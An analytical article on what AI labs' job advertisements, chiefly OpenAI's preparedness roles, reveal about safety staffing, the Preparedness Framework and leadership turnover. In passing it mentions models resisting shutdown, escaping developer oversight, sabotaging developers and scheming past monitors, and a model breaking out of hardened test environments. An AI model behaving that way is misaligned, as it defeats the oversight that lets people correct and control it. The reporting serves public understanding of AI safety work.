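# What AI labs' job advertisements for policy and preparedness roles reveal

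## What lab job advertisements show and what they leave out

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They disclose little about their budgets or staffing plans, but they compete hard for staff and advertise jobs publicly on their careers pages. Some of these jobs deal with the dangers of the labs' own products. In December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicised a search for a Head of Preparedness at $555,000 a year. People naturally treat such a search as evidence of what the company worries about, but the strength of that evidence depends partly on what the job involves, which job titles tend to obscure.

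### Preparedness, safeguards policy and public policy

Preparedness is OpenAI's name for measuring and limiting model capabilities that could cause severe harm. People in these jobs run capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. They also write threat models, which are detailed accounts of who could cause harm with a model, how, and how badly. OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* advertisement, for a job in its Safety Systems department, describes a team that forecasts what models will be able and inclined to do, and tries to have safeguards in place before then.

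Safeguards policy staff set rules for the product. They decide which requests a model should help with and which it should refuse, then make sure those decisions hold in practice. They don't need to know how a bill passes through Congress. OpenAI advertised one such role for someone who can define these boundaries clearly enough for engineers to train them into a model and test them.

People in public policy roles deal with governments and legislation. At OpenAI, this work belongs to a department called Global Affairs. OpenAI (2026) published its public policy agenda under that heading in June.

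The word "policy" in a job title is a poor guide to which of these a job is, and most of the titles that contain it on the two careers pages compared here are not for lobbyists. On OpenAI's careers page of 24 October 2026, "Model Policy Manager, National Security" is a safeguards job, while "Program Manager, National Security Policy Operations" belongs to Global Affairs. Eight titles on that page contain "policy". Five are in the teams that write rules for models and products, one is in Global Affairs, and the other two are in marketing and legal. Five of the six Global Affairs jobs, including "US Congressional Lead", don't have the word in their titles. A month earlier, OpenAI was also advertising "GTM Strategy & Operations, Policy", where GTM ("go-to-market") means selling a product or helping customers adopt it. Anthropic's *Join our team*, in a copy from April 2026, has five "policy"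 titles, of which four are safeguards jobs and the fifth is in internal communications.

### The framework behind the preparedness jobs

Preparedness staff follow written rules. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if it can trace a plausible path to such harm, measure progress along that path, and show that the danger is new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three categories of capability meet these criteria, and each has two thresholds.

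| Tracked category | High threshold | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | The model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
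| AI self-improvement | The model is worth a strong mid-career research engineer to every OpenAI researcher | The model fully automates AI research, for example by delivering a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

The last cell describes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes the next AI systems better. The table leaves out nuclear and radiological capabilities, as well as a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. OpenAI places these in a lower tier of "Research Categories", which it studies without fixed thresholds.

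Crossing a High threshold obliges OpenAI to secure the model during development and, in the biological and cyber categories, to have safeguards against misuse (harm that a person does with a model's help) in place before release. The obligation starts earlier at the Critical threshold, where OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. OpenAI was still applying it on 1 September, when it placed a model at the Critical cybersecurity threshold for the first time, in *Path to Astra*.

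Preparedness staff at OpenAI produce evidence for decisions that the company's leadership makes. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, reviews the threat models and recommends safeguards. Leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

### What the large counts found

*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, is the most careful public count of lab job advertisements. It covers the roles open at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026 and compares the mix at OpenAI and Anthropic with a year earlier. Go-to-market jobs had grown from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI, which made them the largest category at both. Much of the growth was in technical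 staff who help customers use AI. Their share rose from 5% to 11% at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

The article gives no share for safety or for policy of any kind, and it doesn't say whether a safety researcher counts as research, so it can't settle whether the labs are neglecting safety. A team can also grow while its share of openings shrinks. A rise in go-to-market from 17% to 31% of openings reduces the share of everything else from 83% to 69%, but the number of other openings holds steady if the total grows by about a fifth.

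Denain and Hutcheson acknowledge a more basic problem, that an advertisement shows only a wish to hire. Twenty open roles could mean a large team that is expanding or a team that doesn't exist yet, and a single advertisement may produce one hire, ten, or none. Google DeepMind is also hard to assess because Google's existing sales organisation sells its models, so the lab's own jobs page shows little about selling. The same could well be true of its dealings with governments.

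The results of these counts depend on how each defines its categories. The undated newsletter article *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* used an AI coding tool to sort advertisements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and put go-to-market roles at about 40% for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Its go-to-market category includes marketing, partnerships and the engineers whom labs send to work with customers. The OpenAI figure is 12 percentage points above Epoch's, a gap larger than the change Epoch measured over a whole year. Timing may explain some of the difference, but it would be unwise to compare shares from two counts that define their categories differently.

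The same article reports that Anthropic had the most safety openings, while OpenAI's were in conventional security. OpenAI's alignment team, which works on making models act as their developers intend, was not publicly hiring at the time, but by September 2026 the company was advertising for three alignment researchers.

Epoch AI has since applied its approach to China. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) covered six companies in June and again gave no share for safety or policy. Job advertisements anywhere are decent evidence that a line of work exists but weak evidence of its size. In this case, the job descriptions showed that some Chinese labs were working with domestic chips as well as Nvidia's, but not how far the labs had moved from Nvidia's chips to domestic ones.

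### A count of OpenAI's safety and policy openings

OpenAI's careers page lists a team name under each job title, so part of the gap can be filled by hand. The count below groups jobs using those names. The preparedness category includes every job in the Safety Systems and Preparedness teams, plus any other job with "Preparedness" in its title. Safeguards policy includes the Model Policy and Product Policy teams, and public policy includes Global Affairs.

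| Kind of role | 21 September 2026 (817 jobs) | 24 October 2026 (795 jobs) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness, broadly drawn | 13 (1.6%) | 17 (2.1%) |
| Safeguards policy | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.6%) |
| Public policy | 5 (0.6%) | 6 (0.8%) |

All three together had 28 jobs in October, or 3.5% of the jobs on the page. The team labelled Sales alone had 41, not counting the technical staff who work with customers.

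These shares are small under any reasonable counting rule, but they vary a good deal with the rule chosen. The preparedness row is broad. It includes researchers in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and multimodal safety, whose work may have little to do with the framework. Only two October titles contain the word "Preparedness". The row also leaves out the Alignment team's four openings, which would bring it to 21. The safeguards row leaves out Trust & Safety, where much of the enforcement happens. Including its ten jobs would triple the row.

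The total number of listings is also an imprecise measure. OpenAI often lists the same sales job separately for each city, so "Account Director, Large Enterprise" appears seven times in October, while a safety research job open in two cities is usually listed once. This inflates the total and somewhat lowers the safety share.

The changes between the two dates don't mean much either. The number of preparedness jobs rose by four, or nearly a third, but two of the four are for Frontier Assurance, which may simply have started hiring. In Global Affairs the total barely moved, though most of the jobs changed. The leads for South America and for Central and Eastern Europe disappeared, and the congressional lead appeared. The page doesn't show whether OpenAI filled the missing jobs or dropped them.

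One of the new October advertisements is for an "Engineering Manager, Preparedness", in a team of that name. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which the company disputes. The advertisement fits OpenAI's account a little better, though a company can keep a team's name after reorganising its staff.

The same exercise isn't possible with Anthropic's April page, which gives no total and no team names. The page also lists no public policy or recruiter jobs, which is odd for a company hiring on that scale and suggests that the list is incomplete.

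### Senior posts and second-hand text

Counting advertisements works best for jobs that labs fill in bulk from outside. The more senior the post, the less reliably it appears on the careers page. A lab can promote someone, move an executive from another department, or approach a candidate privately, and none of this appears there. The 708-role count includes the same caveat about internal moves and back-channel hires. The absence of an advertisement for a senior safety job therefore shows almost nothing. When a lab does advertise one, the advertisement shows that the lab was willing to look outside, and perhaps that it wanted to be seen looking.

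Recruiters reuse text, so the wording of an advertisement may not reflect a lab's current priorities. In June 2026 a job board carried an OpenAI advertisement for the Preparedness team that described the team's purpose in the same sentences as OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Preparedness*, an undated advertisement that had already closed. The June advertisement says the team watches for catastrophic misuse, while the threat modeler advertisement lists both misuse and misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of ends its developers did not intend. The difference might reflect a real shift in the team's concerns, but the June description could easily be old text that nobody had revised. Details specific to one job, such as its duties and whom it reports to, are a safer basis for inference than the paragraphs about the team.

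### Why the salaries are there

Pay is the detail outsiders notice first, and OpenAI's advertisements probably include it because the law requires it. Since 2023, California has required employers with fifteen or more staff to state a pay range in their job advertisements, and OpenAI's advertisements fit this rule. On the job board page *Open roles at OpenAI*, the listings for a content marketer and a head of "People Science" in San Francisco give pay ranges, while those for an engineer in London and a safety data scientist elsewhere in the United Kingdom do not. *Careers at OpenAI*, a page run by the venture capital firm a16z, has the same split between a marketing job in San Francisco and a management job in Munich. A handful of entries can't prove the cause, but a pay range in a San Francisco advertisement is little evidence of candour or a wish to impress.

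The salary amount is more informative because the employer chooses it. OpenAI offered the San Francisco content marketer $227,000 to $252,000 and the head of People Science $347,000 to $385,000. The preparedness job advertised in June 2026 offered $310,000 to $460,000.

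## OpenAI's advertisement for a Head of Preparedness and the reactions to it

OpenAI offered considerably more, $555,000 a year plus equity, for a Head of Preparedness in San Francisco to run this work. The job became news on 27 December 2025, when Sam Altman wrote about it on X, but one job board's copy of OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness* (2025) is dated 18 December. Job boards may date an advertisement from the day they copied it, so OpenAI could have published it even earlier.

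Altman's post and the advertisement give different impressions of the job, and reporters often relied on the post.

### The duties

OpenAI wanted one person to own its preparedness strategy "end-to-end", establishing threat models, building capability evaluations and coordinating mitigations (measures that make harm less likely, such as training a model to refuse certain requests). These tasks depend on one another. Evaluators use a threat model, such as an amateur trying to make a pathogen, to decide which skills to test for, and the test results show how strong the safeguards need to be. If separate teams do this work without talking to each other, they can build safeguards against the wrong attacker.

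The evaluations also had to keep up with "rapid product cycles", and OpenAI wanted a candidate who was used to tight deadlines. An evaluation has to be finished before a launch to affect it, but a sceptic could also take these requirements to mean that safety work must fit around the release schedule.

The head would also make sure that evaluation results "directly inform" launch decisions, policy choices and safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The head would revise the Preparedness Framework as new risks, capabilities or "external expectations" emerged.

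OpenAI asked for deep technical expertise but not for a degree or a minimum number of years in the field. Its advertisement for a more junior job, *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, lists both a degree and four years of research engineering. Experience of cybersecurity, biosecurity or deceptive models was only "nice to have" for the head. OpenAI seems to have wanted someone who could judge many kinds of evaluations more than a specialist in any one danger.

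### Rank and authority

The job was in the Safety Systems department, where the head would lead a "small, high-impact team". OpenAI didn't say who the head would report to. Many of the people who would have to act on the framework worked elsewhere, in research, engineering, product, and the teams that monitor and enforce usage rules. The head would collaborate with them, and OpenAI wanted someone who could "align diverse stakeholders around safety decisions", which probably means persuading colleagues whom the head can't instruct.

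The advertisement does not give the head authority to stop a release. This alone is weak evidence that the head lacks that authority, since employers seldom list such powers in advertisements, but it matches the framework, which leaves the decision to the company's leadership. Quartz also noted that the framework lets OpenAI adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar protections. Leadership could therefore overrule a head whose evaluations justified a delay and still comply with the framework.

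The Head of Preparedness may have more power through revising the framework than through informing launch decisions, because whoever drafts the thresholds influences which future models will need safeguards before release. The advertisement does not specify who would have to approve the changes.

### Altman's post and the question of mental health

Altman called the job "a critical role at an important time" and wrote that models were starting to present "some real challenges". His first example was their effect on mental health, which he said 2025 had given a preview of. His second was that models had become good enough at computer security to begin finding critical vulnerabilities (Athrappully, 2025, *OpenAI Looking to Hire ‘Head of Preparedness’ to Tackle AI Dangers*). He invited applications from people who wanted to help give defenders strong cyber capabilities while keeping attackers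 from using them. He also mentioned a similar problem with releasing biological capabilities, and the need for confidence that systems able to improve themselves are safe to run.

The advertisement gives "cyber" and "bio" as examples of major risk areas. It doesn't name self-improvement, though the framework covers it, and it doesn't mention harm to users' mental health at all. Another copy of OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness* includes the words "mental health" once, in the list of staff benefits.

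Some reporters nevertheless concluded that the job would include users' mental health. *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025) and *Sam Altman is hiring someone to worry about the dangers of AI* (O'Brien, in The Verge) both list it among the harms that the hire would reduce. Altman's wording doesn't quite support this. He mentioned mental health as an example of a challenge that had already appeared, but in his invitation to apply, he named only cybersecurity, biology and self-improvement as problems that needed work. These correspond to the framework's three tracked categories.

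OpenAI's other preparedness advertisements support the same conclusion. *Data Scientist, Preparedness* mainly covers systems that detect dangerous use in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and includes some work on models that escape control or sabotage their developers. The mitigations researcher would work with experts on misalignment, cybersecurity and biology. Neither job includes protecting users' mental health, nor do the four other preparedness jobs in the pay table below.

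Scale alone doesn't explain the omission. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in September 2025, according to Athrappully. A harm that killed or gravely injured one in 100,000 of them would affect 7,000 people, enough to count as severe under the framework. The requirement that a danger be immediate or impossible to remedy is a likelier reason, though this is an inference. Harm to mental health builds up case by case, so a company has some chance to notice the pattern and change the model, though too late for the people already harmed. A released pathogen might not leave time for any correction.

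Readers can also only infer why Altman put mental health first. OpenAI was facing several wrongful-death suits. In November 2025, plaintiffs filed seven complaints in California alleging that ChatGPT had drawn three people into delusions and encouraged four others to kill themselves. OpenAI was also defending a suit by the family of Adam Raine, who allege that ChatGPT's advice and encouragement led to his death. Gizmodo's *‘This Will Be a Stressful Job’* reported that OpenAI's lawyers had cited violations of the company's rules as a potential cause. Acknowledging the problem while announcing a well-paid safety job would help OpenAI's image. But harm to mental health was also something ordinary readers would recognise, which made it a natural example of why the company needed someone in the role. Altman may have had both reasons, and his post doesn't show which mattered more.

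Cybersecurity offers a more direct explanation for the timing of the search. Rogelberg reports that OpenAI warned earlier in December that some upcoming models could pose a "high" cybersecurity risk. If "high" referred to the framework's High threshold, someone would soon have to coordinate the safeguards that threshold requires.

### The salary in proportion

Press accounts of the search led with the $555,000 compensation. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures* later called it unusually high. It was high by ordinary standards, but not far above what OpenAI has offered people in less senior roles in the same field.

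The closest comparison is OpenAI's *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, who would prepare for AI systems that speed up AI research and earn a base salary of up to $500,000. The maximum is $405,000 for OpenAI's *Security Preparedness Lead, Coding Agents* (2026), who would protect the company's internal AI agents from attackers. The maximum for OpenAI's *Researcher, Preparedness* is between those two. The threat modeler described earlier has the lowest maximum of the six.

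| Job | Advertised base pay | How far $555,000 exceeds the top figure |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety | $380,000–$500,000 | 11% |
| Researcher, Preparedness | $310,000–$460,000 | 21% |
| Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations | $295,000–$445,000 | 25% |
| Security Preparedness Lead, Coding Agents | $293,000–$405,000 | 37% |
| Data Scientist, Preparedness | $347,000–$400,000 | 39% |
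| Threat Modeler, Preparedness | $325,000 | 71% |

An 11% premium over the best-paid researcher is modest for the person in charge. The comparison isn't exact, because several of these advertisements are undated and at least two are from the middle of 2026, by which time OpenAI may have raised its pay. The self-improvement job has the highest pay range of the research jobs in the table, which could mean that OpenAI thinks the work is especially important or just that few people can do it.

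OpenAI listed a single pay figure, $555,000, for the Head of Preparedness, while most of its advertisements list a range. The difference probably means little, because OpenAI also listed a single figure for the threat modeler and called the $555,000 an estimate that could vary with the candidate's skills and experience.

Base salary is also the smaller part of what OpenAI pays. The company's stock-based compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). A head of preparedness with average equity would get nearly three times as much in stock as in salary. The average may overstate what a typical employee receives, since a few very large grants would pull it up, but a senior hire is unlikely to get one of the smallest grants. The advertisement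 offers "generous equity" without giving an amount, so the salary that made headlines is a poor measure of what OpenAI was willing to spend on the job.

### An impossible job, or one for a loyal executive

Business Insider's *Why OpenAI's $555,000 head of preparedness role may be hard to fill* contains the most substantial criticism of the job. Maura Grossman, a research professor of computer science at the University of Waterloo, called it "close to an impossible job" because its holder would sometimes need to tell Altman to slow down or give up certain goals, at a company that releases products very quickly. The advertisement partly supports her view, because it gives the head responsibility for the safety work but no stated power over the schedule.

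But if an evaluation clearly shows that a model has crossed the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity, the head can point to OpenAI's written commitment on safeguards, and an executive who still wants to launch may have to explain why to the board committee. The commitment helps much less when the results are ambiguous and a launch is days away. Grossman's description probably fits those cases better.

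The article predicted that the job would be hard to fill, but OpenAI soon filled it, hiring Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026. The hire shows that someone qualified was willing to try, but not whether the job is doable.

Richard Lachman, a professor of digital media at Toronto Metropolitan University, expected OpenAI to look for someone who could protect its public image on safety while letting it keep growing and releasing products quickly, "not quite a 'yes person'" but "on brand". He thought an experienced technology executive would suit the job better than an academic, because academics tend to be more cautious. The advertisement offers little support for this, since the duties it lists are technical and don't include speaking for the company in public. However, a company that wanted a loyal executive would be unlikely to say so in an advertisement.

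### Publicity and legal protection

The Independent's *ChatGPT maker hiring ‘head of preparedness’ to deal with dangerous AI* (2025) noted that OpenAI has sometimes been accused of exaggerating the power and danger of its technology to promote its products and attract investment. On this view, the search for someone to contain that danger is also a kind of advertising.

This explains Altman's post better than it explains the advertisement, which had been open for at least nine days and mostly lists dry technical duties. A chief executive's post also attracts more candidates, so it could serve both publicity and a real search. The cybersecurity warning looks less like an exaggerated sales pitch now that OpenAI has placed a model at the Critical threshold, though a sceptic could object that OpenAI made that judgement itself.

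Gizmodo saw the job as partly about legal liability. It said the head would find new ways in which products might hurt people, then work out terms on which OpenAI could keep selling them without being liable for the damage. Gizmodo added that this person would be under heavy commercial pressure, since Altman had implied that revenue could grow from about $13 billion a year to $100 billion in less than two years. The pressure is real, but the liability argument doesn't fit the lawsuits OpenAI was facing, which concern individual users. The framework is about catastrophes with thousands of victims. Following it perfectly would do little for OpenAI's defence in the Raine case, though it might help more if someone used a model in a large cyberattack and the victims sued.

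### One responsible person

Quartz wrote that the search might be a sign of an industry growing up, or of a company hiring someone to stand "closer to the blast radius". OpenAI's decision to put one person in charge supports the first reading. Critics complain that AI companies treat danger as a matter of opinion, and Quartz described the job as OpenAI's answer, "an org chart with a directly responsible individual".

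The argument for putting one person in charge has some merit. When several teams share a problem, each can assume that another is handling it, and it may be impossible to establish afterwards who should have acted. If one person is responsible for threat models, evaluations and mitigations, it is clear who should receive colleagues' warnings and answer the board's questions.

A picture caption in O'Brien's article read "ISO corporate scapegoat", where ISO means "in search of". The joke works because OpenAI made the head "directly responsible" for the evaluations and safeguards, while leadership kept the decision to release. If a launch went badly, the head could take the blame for someone else's decision. A public record of the head's advice would be good protection against this, but the advertisement doesn't mention one.

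The benefits of putting one person in charge also depend on the arrangement lasting. By August 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson was describing a different one, in which separate research leaders for the three tracked categories all reported to the company's head of safety, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

### Whether the search came late

O'Brien also thought it "a little late in the game" for OpenAI to be assigning someone to mental health, after several cases in which chatbots were implicated in teenagers' suicides. This criticism doesn't apply to this job, because mental health was not among the advertised duties. Rogelberg reports that during 2025 OpenAI had already set up an eight-member council on users' wellbeing and changed how ChatGPT responds in sensitive conversations. It is fair to ask whether OpenAI did so soon enough,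 but the advertisement has little bearing on that question.

The charge of lateness is stronger when applied to preparedness itself. OpenAI had formed its preparedness team in 2023, so the job was not new. According to Engadget's *OpenAI is hiring a new Head of Preparedness*, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, one of the executives who had taken over the role, announced in July 2025 that he was moving to recruiting. The job-board copy of the advertisement is dated five months later.

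## Who held the preparedness post before and after the advertisement

The delay was longer than five months, because Candela had left preparedness well before he moved to recruiting. On 14 April 2025, the day before OpenAI published *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), he announced on LinkedIn that he had become an "intern" on a team building healthcare applications three weeks earlier. He therefore left preparedness in late March, nearly nine months before the date on the earliest known copy of the advertisement.

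Anyone tracking turnover in OpenAI's senior safety jobs through its careers page would have missed most of it, because the company did not advertise the jobs every time they fell vacant.

| Date | Change | Advertisement for the post |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Aleksander Mądry sets up the preparedness team | None known for the head, but a public call for staff |
| July 2024 | Mądry moves to research on reasoning and Candela takes over | None known |
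| Late March 2025 | Candela leaves and OpenAI names no successor | None known until 18 December 2025 |
| 3 February 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro arrives from Anthropic | Open by 18 December 2025 |
| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, leaves and Saachi Jain becomes interim head | None known |
| Around the end of July 2026 | Scandinaro moves to work on recursive self-improvement | None known |

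OpenAI had no named head of preparedness for a little over ten months, from late March 2025 to 3 February 2026, which is longer than either Candela or Scandinaro held the post. OpenAI announced a hire less than seven weeks after advertising the job, so a shortage of candidates probably doesn't explain the vacancy.

### Mądry and Candela

The new team's first public call for staff came in late 2023, from an OpenAI employee writing as leopold on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people worried about AI. The team would be the company's main one for evaluating and forecasting catastrophic risk, and would maintain the rules that became the Preparedness Framework. Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, already led the team.

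One reader asked whether senior management would listen if the team concluded that OpenAI should stop trying to build human-level AI. The reader later complained of getting no answer. Another replied that paying people to study the dangers was worthwhile in itself, and that no single company could solve the problem by stopping while its competitors carried on. Two years later, Grossman had much the same doubts about the job as the first reader.

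Mądry led the team for less than a year. The Information reported that OpenAI's leadership told staff he would take on a "bigger role within the research organization", though a person who saw the announcement thought the new job looked much less prominent. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), two executives, Candela and Lilian Weng, then oversaw preparedness. Weng left the company in November 2024. Tejal Patwardhan, an early member of the team, took over its daily management. All of these people already worked at OpenAI, and the company announced none of the changes publicly at the time.

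When Candela also left, OpenAI changed the structure instead of naming a successor. A spokesperson said in April 2025 that the company had put all governance of preparedness work under the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, and had distributed the work itself across several teams. The vacancy was therefore partly a choice, and although people were still running evaluations, nobody had the job OpenAI later advertised, which was to oversee the whole programme. OpenAI reversed that choice with the December advertisement, which described preparedness as a continuing "major priority" but did not mention that the post had been empty since the spring.

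### Scandinaro's six months

Altman announced Scandinaro's appointment on X, calling him "by far the best candidate" and promising to work with him on changes across the company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Scandinaro had worked on safety at Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded partly because they thought OpenAI took too few precautions. He wrote that AI could bring great benefits but also "extreme and even irrecoverable harm", and that there was little time to prepare.

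In the same month, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. This supports the idea that the cyber threshold explains the timing of the search, although by then the company had gone most of a year of rapid progress without a head of preparedness.

Scandinaro held the post for just under six months, if the reported date of his move is right. He left it after a larger reorganisation. On 10 July 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI was merging its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, was leaving. According to Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026), this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead. Agarwal also left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs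 in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

Mark Chen, the chief research officer, gave two reasons for the merger. He told Wired that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. He also said that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate. Both are sensible reasons to bring the teams closer together, but they don't show that safety staff gained influence. A safety lead who reports to a research executive may find it harder to oppose a launch that the executive wants.

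Gizmodo also had mixed views. OpenAI had already closed its superalignment, AGI readiness and mission alignment teams, and Gizmodo compared leading safety there to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional band that keeps losing its drummers. But it acknowledged that a young industry might still be working out where safety checks belong, and it found no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting them to release products faster.

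Stan reported that OpenAI was searching for a permanent successor to Heidecke, but no advertisement for his post is known. The closest is OpenAI's advertisement for a *Technical Lead, Safety Research* in the same department, which had closed by late August. The pay range was $460,000 to $555,000, so a technical lead could earn as much in base salary as the Head of Preparedness. By 18 August a company spokesperson was calling Jain "our head of safety", without the word "interim". OpenAI may have ended its search by promoting her, or the spokesperson may just have shortened her title.

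### The disputed disbanding

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July and given its responsibilities to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people in charge of biological risk and cyber risk. The company described the change as streamlining ahead of its expected stock market listing. But an OpenAI spokesperson then told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the research leaders for the three tracked categories all reported to Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

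The two accounts agree on more than the denial suggests. In both, senior people run the work subject by subject, and neither includes a new Head of Preparedness. OpenAI doesn't appear to have named one since. TNW also reports that nobody seems to have lost a job. The accounts disagree about whether these people still form a team. If the group kept its name, budget line and regular meetings but lost its own leader, OpenAI could still call it a team, even though a former member could reasonably say it had gone.

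The loss of the dedicated head matters more than the name when interpreting the December advertisement. OpenAI had advertised for one person to run the whole programme, and within eight months it had returned to something close to its April 2025 arrangement. Jain connects the three subjects, but she also runs the rest of the company's safety work.

TNW makes a fair case for the new structure. Colleagues can send warnings to a central risk team and then forget them, while specialists who sit with the engineers can influence a model during development. The drawback is that OpenAI loses the single responsible person it had advertised for.

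Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of recursive self-improvement. He may be the research leader for self-improvement, though the spokesperson didn't name him. TNW called the brief narrower and probably harder, but it is still an important one. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, and that it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

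### What the junior advertisements recorded

The team descriptions in OpenAI's junior preparedness advertisements mostly did not reflect these upheavals. In a copy from January 2025, when Candela was in charge, OpenAI wrote that the team watched for "misuse risks whose impact could be catastrophic (not necessarily existential)", meaning that they need not threaten human survival. OpenAI used the same phrase, without the brackets, in a threat modeler advertisement copied in April 2026, under Scandinaro. Between those dates, the team lost its head, OpenAI spread its work across several other teams, and a new head arrived.

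The wording had changed by mid-July. In an advertisement for what looks like the same threat modeler job, at the same $325,000, OpenAI called Preparedness "a critical Safety Research team" and gave it the task of predicting models' "misalignment propensities" as well as their capabilities. This is better evidence of a real shift than a comparison between different jobs, because someone must have rewritten the text. The shift is mostly one of emphasis, since the new version still covers misuse alongside loss of control, in which a model escapes its developers' oversight.

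Differences between jobs are less informative, since hiring managers seem to adjust the standard text to suit each one. OpenAI's April 2026 advertisement for a researcher on loss of control omits the word "misuse", but that researcher would not study misuse. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks*, from June, mentions both misuse and misalignment. In the self-improvement advertisement, OpenAI promises to keep "misalignment safeguards, alignment tools, and on track". Other versions have "security measures" before "on track", so someone apparently cut too much when editing the standard sentence by hand.

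The "Safety Research" label may not have come from the July merger. OpenAI's *Researcher, Loss of Control* also had the label in July, whereas the April version had placed the team in Safety Systems, so the change could reflect the merger. But Safety Research was also the name of a group within Safety Systems, and the threat modeler job remained in Safety Systems. The dates on the copies show only that the new wording was up by then, so OpenAI may have written it before the merger.

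On 21 June, OpenAI's data scientist advertisement still used the older misuse wording, although other June advertisements used the newer text.

The mitigations advertisement still described a Preparedness team on 10 August, but this barely helps to decide between OpenAI's denial and the Financial Times report. It is plausible that the advertisement was correct, as the denial implies. It is also plausible that the Financial Times is right, in which case the team had been gone for about ten days and nobody had revised the page. The self-improvement advertisement is slightly better evidence for OpenAI, because it still said "Preparedness is hiring" on 15 October, when the company had had longer to correct it. The engineering manager advertisement that appeared that autumn is better still, because it was new.

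OpenAI had stopped accepting applications for its *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks* role by late August. The company may have filled the job or dropped it in the reorganisation.

The self-improvement advertisement gave outsiders one early clue to Scandinaro's reported move into the same field. It was up by mid-June, about six weeks before the move. The researcher would test whether monitors can catch a scheming model, track how much of OpenAI's research had been automated, and prototype ways to verify compliance with future AI safety agreements. OpenAI warned that the group might "need to rapidly scale". Scandinaro's team was already hiring in this area, so the move looks less like a way of sidelining him. The advertisement gave no sign that he would give up the rest of his job to do it.

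### Whether the work continued

Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team until he quit in 2024, told the Financial Times that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favour of building shiny products, nearly the same complaint he made when he resigned. He knows the company well, but he left two years before this reorganisation and joined Anthropic, a competitor, so his comment is better evidence of a long-standing problem than of what happened in July.

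Events in the following weeks don't fit a literal reading of his claim. On 7 August, about a week after the reported disbanding, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had. Apart from the team's name, these assessments are the best evidence that preparedness work survived.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

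In response to the finding, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, strengthened the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and limited access to its most advanced cyber capabilities. In a set of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that had stopped caring about severe risks would be unlikely to accept these delays and restrictions, or to publicise a finding likely to attract regulators' attention.

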